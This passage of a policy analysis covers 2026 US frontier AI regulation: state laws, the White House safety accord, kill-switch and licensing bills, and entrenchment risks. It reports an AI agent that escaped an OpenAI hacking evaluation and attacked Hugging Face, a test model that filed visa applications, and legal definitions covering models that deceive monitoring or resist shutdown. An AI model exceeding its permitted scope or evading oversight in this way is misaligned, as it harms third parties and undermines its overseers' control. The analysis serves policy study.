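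*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a more favourable account, describing the law as a way to gather evidence. Legislating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the power to check what they say. Regulators can later use this evidence to write better rules.

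How well this works depends on decisions that California is still making, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their plans must be and how officials sort through incident reports. Singer and colleagues say the state needs to expand its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. On their account, the verification in "trust but verify" is still unfinished. Some people who worked on the study have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office, but they still ask for stronger checks.

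The companies have meanwhile grown more comfortable with the state laws. OpenAI had told Wiener that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. It still prefers federal rules, but in June 2026 it published a plan for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress could also weaken the state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges a draft federal bill to be the best framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

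## How did the US government respond to AI agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026?

The disasters that worried SB 1047's sponsors during the fight over the bill were hypothetical. Then in July 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked another company. Reporters and legislators said the model had gone rogue, an everyday way of describing misalignment. If such descriptions steer people toward fixes inside AI companies, we would expect Washington to have left the problem to the companies. The White House mostly did, but the leading bills in Congress gave outsiders more power as the year went on.

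### The incidents

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced in mid-July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that measures models' hacking ability by prompting them to attempt advanced hacks. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it was strengthening the protections around its training and tests.

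The agent was misaligned in the ordinary sense, since OpenAI had not meant it to attack anyone outside the test. But people at OpenAI may have contributed to the breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarizes a late September New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Executives had reportedly pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. If the report is right, the breach resembles Uber's fatal crash in 2018, and retraining the model would address only part of the cause.

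In another incident, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026).

The companies also used the term "misalignment." Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" could do real damage, and that it might face unpredictable legal claims.

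### Six companies promise to police themselves

On 29 September, after a meeting with President Trump, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later reports list under its parent, SpaceX. They committed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, adopt technical controls that stop models from hacking, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress.

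The White House announced no penalties. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He doubted that outsiders could do much better, because such complex models are hard for them to examine. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitments a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, answered that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

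The commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. The last three columns of this table show the results of the three tests used for other measures.

| Deadline | Commitment | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop the company |
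|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company | The company | Its management |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The accord in broad terms, then company and auditor | The auditor | Its management |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The company | Anyone can see whether it has appeared | Its management |
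| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The company | The company, perhaps with its auditor | Its management |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | The company | Directors | The board |

Four of the five items are in-house fixes. The board committee may be independent of the chief executive, but directors are part of the company, and the companies have only agreed to "aim" to hold the meeting. The auditor comes from outside, but the company chooses the auditor, and Stan notes that there is no set date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

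The task force adds some political pressure. Trump announced it in early October, the week after he met the executives (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Anthropic's visa incident prompted its first "action", and it adopted a charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It also told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But on the day after the companies agreed to the dates, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relayed a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

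### Can a company refuse federal review?

Observers disagree about how much choice the companies have. Duball describes American policy as self-regulation, but Hashim and colleagues think that the administration already decides which models can be released, and that a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this practice.

The review is formally voluntary. Trump set it up in an executive order of 2 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face breach. Under the order, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, and the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

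Other law firms were less sure that the scheme would stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the considerable machinery behind it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for a government access period, which suggests that they may not be able to safely ignore the scheme.

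The government also has powers outside the order. That month, the Commerce Department used one of them to put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Roll Call reported. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June.

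Federal review is therefore voluntary in law, though a company that refuses it faces a government that has already forced one developer to take its models offline. One order against models already on sale doesn't show that every release needs approval in practice. Under a licensing system, companies would have to apply and would know the criteria. Companies and the public have less certainty now than they would with licensing, because officials can intervene without having said in advance what would prompt them to.

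The export controls were an external constraint on all three tests. They also had little to do with misalignment, because the worry was that people would misuse the model.

### A switch the government could order companies to use

On 23 July, days after Hugging Face's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

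Lieu justified the bill almost entirely by the risk of misalignment. He said that powerful systems "can go rogue" and may resist human intervention, so the government needed the authority to shut them down. Two campaign groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill for the same reason.

Company engineers would still build the shutdown switch, but officials could decide when to use it. Outsiders would have very little power before that point. The bill, as Roll Call describes it, would not require anyone to test a model before training or release. As with SB 1047's shutdown rule, the switch would not reach copies outside the developer's control.

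### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began earlier, as a draft that its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated in early June. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill in the same week as the kill-switch bill.

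According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on bigger companies:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
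- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but the company would still write its own plan and identify its own risk thresholds. The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also bring misalignment directly into law. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control, and a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report it to the government.

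The verifiers are a stronger check than ordinary auditors. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the tests and methods it plans to use. Once licensed, it can see a company's unredacted records at any time. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to act on sound advice. This risk gives the verifier a reason not to be lenient with a paying client.

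Verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. This is close to Korinek and Balwit's test of whether the benefit *b* exceeds the harm *h*. The hard part is estimating *b* and *h*. A company that expects its next model to cure diseases can put *b* very high, and the bill lets verifiers set out their own assessment methods in their plans.

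If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in court. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

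A catastrophe here means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach caused no harm on that scale, so the secretary could have suspended OpenAI's model only by showing that it might soon do far worse. Ordinary violations of the reporting and audit rules carry fines of up to $1 million each per day, so one violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. The maximum fine for a first violation under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

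The bill has weaknesses of its own. The under secretary may raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so the law would not cover dangerous models that need less computation. None of the bill's nine sections is devoted to setting up the office that would enforce it, which *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers have no route for reporting violations.

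ARI also objected to the bill's preemption, or overriding, of some state laws. The bill would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The preemption would not affect general laws, laws protecting children or rules about how people use AI. The bill would therefore strengthen federal control but remove the strictest outside checks that states had passed.

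### From preemption to a federal floor

By September the Senate was discussing a stronger bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators wanted to make companies show they were taking reasonable precautions and to let the commerce secretary demand proof. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Other senators' proposals included a kill-switch bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, and a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

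On 16 September a coalition sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited the summer's incidents and called the danger catastrophic and plausibly existential. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to keep states free to go further.

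Two months later, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would meet all three demands. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She answered Trump's praise of self-policing by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy, a Republican from Utah, wanted outsiders to check the companies' work and states to remain able to set their own safeguards.

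Hashim and colleagues judge the discussion draft that followed in early December to be the strongest of the three serious bills then before Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. (The draft also has a liability clause.)

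SAFE is also the first bill to deal with the speed of AI development. It would let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. In-house fixes can make each model safer, but a company has little reason to slow down alone while its competitors carry on.

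The limits would be hard to apply. They would require a measure of capability that could show when progress was too fast, and a company could aim for slow progress on the official measure while advancing quickly in other areas. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check but less directly tied to danger. The secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill's other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

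Trahan also revised FRONTIER. Her new version no longer preempts stronger state laws and would let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill may have lost its Republican co-leader because it dropped preemption, or the two may not have finished negotiating.

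### Anthropic's own bill

On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft of an alternative federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the July version of FRONTIER.

Like FRONTIER, the draft requires outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. But the evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

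Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a dangerous model. It would have to make its own case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the court would owe no deference to either. The court would also have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who worked on SB 1047, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider what might happen if it let the model continue.

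The preemption clause goes further than FRONTIER's. It would override the state frontier laws and also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make court orders against developers harder to get than they are today.

Anthropic has reason to fear officials acting alone, since the June export controls took its models offline. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it feared the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. FRONTIER addresses the same fear by letting the secretary act first, then making the order expire unless the secretary can justify it. Anthropic's draft would require the government to win its case before acting, which is a serious drawback if a model has already escaped its developer's control.

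Hashim prefers the draft's rules on company security to FRONTIER's and welcomes its provisions on containment failures and automated AI research. The draft would also legally require outside evaluation, which the White House accord does not. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

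Even with a narrower preemption clause, Anthropic's 2026 draft bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Introducing detailed rules would require a new act of Congress, although Anthropic had expected in 2024 that such rules might make sense within a few years.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop the company | Stronger state laws |
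|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | The company, within federal minimum requirements | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft, October | No federal safety standard | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER, December | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verifiers | The government | Kept |
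| SAFE draft, December | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce secretary | Kept |

### Did talk of rogue models favour in-house fixes?

Trump's remarks are the best evidence in these events for the critics' strong claim. He described the models as too complex for outsiders to examine and left that work to the companies. Critics warn about this move from a technical cause to an in-house remedy. But his June order had ruled out licensing before any agent attacked Hugging Face, so he may have cited the models' complexity to justify a policy he already preferred. His administration had also been willing to use export controls to force Anthropic to act.

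Campaigners and legislators responded to the same incidents by calling for external constraints. The groups that signed the September letter cited escaped models as a reason for government standards, as did Lieu and Jacobs. Bills also became stricter toward companies as such incidents accumulated. In June the leading House draft would have overridden state laws, but by December none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Talk of rogue models can't fully explain this change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that they had been planning legislation on independent testing. Still, if such talk had the effect that critics fear, support for outside control should have weakened over those months.

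The accord could also have weakened support for legislation, as the offer of green energy weakened support for a carbon tax in experiments. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for a federal law that Trump opposes. But there is no clear sign that the companies' promises satisfied the legislators who wanted more. SAFE and the MONITOR Act both appeared after the accord, and the Senate had no timetable for a vote even before it.

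The companies' behaviour fits the weak claim better. Anthropic warned investors about misalignment, joined a pact that left nearly all the judging to its signatories, and drafted a law that would make it hard for officials to stop a model. It held much the same view of state power in 2024, before the incidents.

None of the bills had become law by early December. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Until a bill becomes law, the only binding dates for the six companies are the ones they agreed to.

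## Would licensing frontier models protect the companies already in the lead?

Under their promises to the White House, six AI companies judge most of their own work. Licensing would give that judgement to a regulator, because nobody could release a powerful model without its approval. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a licensing bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026. His office called it part of a "major AI safety package" in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

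The entrenchment argument against licensing is that it would protect established companies from new ones. A company can gain from a rule it doesn't control if the rule burdens its competitors more. Schiff warned in September that AI regulation should not be used to "lock in monopolies". If licensing does that, people who demand it because they fear misalignment will end up giving the leading labs more power over AI.

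### Where the proposal came from

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the idea famous at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also asked for independent audits and safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He said the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

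Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a model once it is available, and that the capabilities then spread, so punishment after the event may come too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option.

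The senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed licensing in a legislative framework that September. By 2025 they had moved to compulsory testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

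### From application to revocation

A licensing law has to define who needs a licence. The 2023 framework from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office covered companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Dozens of models have since overtaken GPT-4, and anyone can download many of them. Taken literally, the 2023 wording would now cover much of the industry. The 2025 bill used a compute threshold instead.

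The developer then applies, giving the regulator information about the model and how it manages risk. A licence can cover a whole company, as in banking, or a single product, as with drugs. A company licence is quicker for a developer with many models, because the developer goes through the main examination only once. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would require approval before a model's release, which is closer to drug licensing.

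The applicant can produce the evidence of safety itself, as drug companies do with clinical trials, or someone else can run the tests. Under the MONITOR Act, independent verification organisations would run them within a system set up by a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The rival SAFE AI Act draft would have government staff do the testing.

The regulator then approves the model, refuses it or approves it with conditions. The effect of licensing depends heavily on what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. A plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 would require a government evaluation before release, but Khan points out that the evaluators couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if they ran late. Under that rule, an understaffed agency would be a weak check. If a missed deadline counts as refusal instead, an understaffed agency could delay a safe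 model for months.

A licence usually comes with continuing duties. The 2023 framework listed risk management, testing before release, data governance and reports of harmful incidents. It also gave the oversight body power to audit applicants, and suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too, which would make it harder for the industry to win over all of its enforcers.

The regulator can withdraw the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or new evidence shows that the model is dangerous. This threat is weaker against a large company, because an official can shut down a start-up's model without much disruption but will hesitate to shut down one that thousands of hospitals and banks rely on. The same rule may therefore constrain the leading companies less than their smaller competitors.

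### Why an industry might want to be regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A company with a great deal at stake will pay for lobbyists, while each customer loses too little to bother. One of the most valuable things the state can offer an industry is control over who enters it. Stigler noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938.

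*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a leader sells *q* subscriptions, and a new rule adds *a* to its cost per subscription. The rule adds more to smaller rivals' costs per subscription, so they raise prices or leave, and the market price rises by *p*. If the leader's sales stay the same, its profit changes by *q* × (*p* − *a*), so it gains whenever *p* is greater than *a*. For example, if the rule costs the leader $1 per subscription but lets it charge $2 more, its profit rises by $1 per subscription.

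Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, because even a small developer has to hire lawyers and testers, so licensing takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. A threshold could limit that share. If a licence cost $5 million, for example, and developers with training budgets below $100 million were exempt, no developer would spend more than the equivalent of 5% of its training budget on a licence.

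| Training budget | Cost as a share of budget, everyone covered | With the $100 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $110 million | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The threshold fully protects the smallest developers but does nothing for a developer just above the threshold, which is more likely to challenge the leaders soon. That developer may also hold its budget at $99 million to avoid the rule. A sliding scale would remove the sudden jump in requirements at the threshold.

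Figures from other kinds of regulation suggest that the assumed cost matters a lot. In fiscal year 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, which would be 22% of a $20 million budget but 0.9% of a $500 million one. The agency can waive the fee for a small company's first application. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated a much lower cost, €193,000 to €330,000, for a company to set up a quality management system for high-risk AI. Even the higher figure is under 2% of a €20 million budget. A frontier licence would probably cost far more than such a system because it would require specialised tests and strong security.

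Waiting can cost more than complying. A three-month review would cost a newcomer that spends $10 million a month $30 million, six times the $5 million in the example. The newcomer would have nothing else to sell in the meantime, while an established company could keep selling its previous model. But delay can also hurt the leader if only the most advanced models have to wait, because competitors just below the threshold gain three months to catch up.

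Existing proposals limit the burden by company size. The June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used a revenue threshold, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with those in state laws. Their later FRONTIER Act required licensed verifiers only for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. At that scale, a $5 million cost wouldn't shield the leading companies from competition, because a newcomer without that much money couldn't afford to build the model anyway.

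### Evidence from privacy, drugs and China

The closest thing to a large experiment is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as showing advertisements or counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers. The market became 17% more concentrated by the usual index, and Google and Facebook gained share.

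Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger change among apps. It estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. A drop in new entrants leaves fewer companies that might one day replace the leaders, even though it doesn't always increase the leaders' market share.

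The GDPR is an imperfect guide to licensing because it covers almost any business that handles personal data, and doesn't require businesses to get a regulator's permission first. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because big names felt safer while nobody knew how officials would enforce the law. A licence could instead help small suppliers. A hospital might buy a model from a start-up it has never heard of because a regulator has approved it.

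Drug approval is a better match, and its evidence is less favorable to licensing. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that American drug regulation severely reduced small firms' research productivity. Large firms lost less productivity, and the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for the loss. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this pattern.

China offers a counterexample from AI itself. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, which in practice means getting official approval. The internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies now compete fiercely and publish the best open-weight models. But the assessment is mostly about political and other forbidden content. It probably costs a company less to prove that its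 chatbot avoids certain subjects than to prove that a model won't escape its developer's control.

These cases show a real risk that broad rules with high fixed costs will entrench established companies, but none involved a licence that applies only to a handful of the largest ones.

### Can a regulator say what is safe?

Licensing can favour the leading companies through what the standard requires as well as what it costs to meet. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) assessed whether the US government could make disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing rules work. They found that a safety standard for a general model is hard to define without knowing what people will use the model for. They also expected trouble with supervision and enforcement, and asked whether licences would strengthen incumbents.

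Guha and colleagues warn mainly about mismatch, where a rule controls something other than the source of the harm. In 2010, after scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome, commentators feared that amateurs would soon build deadly viruses, but that did not happen. Similar fears in 2023 led to calls for licensing language models. Guha and colleagues showed that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those a chatbot had given to students who were asked to plan a pandemic. They suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more good than licensing.

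The models they discuss were much weaker than today's, so the Wikipedia comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The mismatch argument also applies mainly to misuse. A supplier of raw materials can refuse a suspicious customer, but it can't stop an agent that breaks out of its developer's test environment. Controls on the developer are better suited to the danger from misaligned models.

The lack of an agreed standard is a harder objection to answer. A new agency that doesn't know what to require will probably ask the most experienced people, who work at the leading companies. It may then make those companies' practices a legal requirement, and a newcomer with a cheaper way of making models safe would have to prove that its method is equivalent.

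Private verifiers could reduce this problem or add to it. The Foundation for American Innovation defends the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers with a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach them. Developers avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and the Commerce Department revokes the licences of those that do biased or shoddy work.

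Lorica (2026) doubts this in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, citing the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that issued them. Licensing checkers can also entrench them, as happened with these agencies. The American securities regulator began to recognise certain agencies for official purposes in 1975, and by the early 2000s, after mergers and few new approvals, only three had that status. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes safeguards in the FRONTIER Act against such problems, including a public register, disclosure of who owns each verifier and a yearly check on its independence. Khan argues that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs to assess.

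### What the companies have asked for

Stigler's theory predicts that the leading AI companies would ask for licences and keep asking. OpenAI did ask in 2023, and Guha and colleagues write that Microsoft also called for them. Google preferred to have existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open models. Meta published its models' parameters at the time, so it had its own interest in the outcome.

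Altman had dropped the request by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The plan OpenAI published a year later kept the government's tests but did not let the government refuse approval.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill let the government block a model only with a court's approval. The model also had to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

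Trade groups have been more favorable toward bills that replace state rules with a single federal one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that two of the largest, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, praised the June House draft. That draft did not require anyone to get a model approved.

This record fits a different kind of capture from the one Stigler described. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academics the companies fund, and nine mentioned control of information. These are opinions from a small group, not measurements of influence, but they match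 what has happened since. Companies have put much more effort into weakening duties than into raising barriers to entry.

Licensing could still protect the leading companies even though they oppose it. A company may resist a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the company itself, if it expects to lose more from delays than it would gain from higher prices. It may also oppose licensing now but use it to its advantage later, once it has allies in the agency. But the companies' opposition is some evidence against the suspicion that they talk about catastrophe mainly to bring about licensing.

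Secret or informal control may favour the leaders more than a licence would. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in early August the administration settled the terms of its "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish them. A start-up can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could raise their concerns in person, since both sat beside Trump at a meeting of G7 leaders and AI executives in June.

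### Would a licence forbid open-weight models?

Cheaper applications would not satisfy people who object to licensing because of its effect on open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, fix it and switch it off. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can do none of these things to other people's copies. If a licence requires continuing control, no developer of an open-weight model can comply, however careful or rich it is. The licence then in effect bans open-weight models, and the companies that sell access to closed models lose some of their most important competitors.

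Open models limit what the leading companies can charge. They let a hospital keep its records on its own machines, and let researchers study a model without its maker's permission. Some of those researchers work on safety, so banning open models would also leave more of the knowledge about misalignment inside the labs. An American licence wouldn't remove Chinese models that people have already downloaded. The government could accept that gap, though the rule would then mostly handicap American open developers, or it could try to close the gap by restricting what people may download and run.

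The SAFE AI Act draft is vulnerable to this criticism. It would hold models to government standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A developer might even be liable for the actions of a model that a stranger had retrained, unless the final text excludes such cases. A cautious company could avoid that risk by never publishing its models' parameters.

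Companies' conduct in 2026 gives the objection some support. In July, when the administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the limits. Masnick reports on the technology site Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed that they hadn't, and that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, didn't sign but denied wanting a ban. All three earn money from closed models, and Nvidia had a commercial interest too, because it sells chips to people who run open ones.

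Defenders of licensing can answer much of this. A high threshold exempts most open models, including nearly everything that universities and start-ups publish. Lawmakers can also relax some duties for open models above the threshold, as the EU's AI Act does by excusing their developers from certain paperwork unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Free testing in a public laboratory would remove much of the cost of an application, and a small developer wouldn't need its own experts on biological weapons.

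None of these answers helps the developer of an open frontier model, and on that case the two sides really do disagree. Nobody can recall such a model once it is published, which makes a licence hard to comply with but is also the best reason to examine the model first. A law could require a demanding test before publication and impose no later duties that the developer can't carry out. The test would have to assume that someone will remove the model's safeguards. Some models would fail and stay closed, which defenders of open models would still count as a loss. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much more harm people could do with these models than with the tools they already have.

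### Designs that would protect the leaders

A licensing scheme is most likely to entrench today's leading companies if it covers every general-purpose model, charges every applicant the same fee and sets no firm timetable, though other design choices matter nearly as much.

| Choice | More likely to protect the leaders | Less likely to |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Every developer of a general-purpose model | Only the biggest developers, with lighter duties in between |
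| Who pays | Each applicant, at a flat rate | Applicants in proportion to revenue, or the public |
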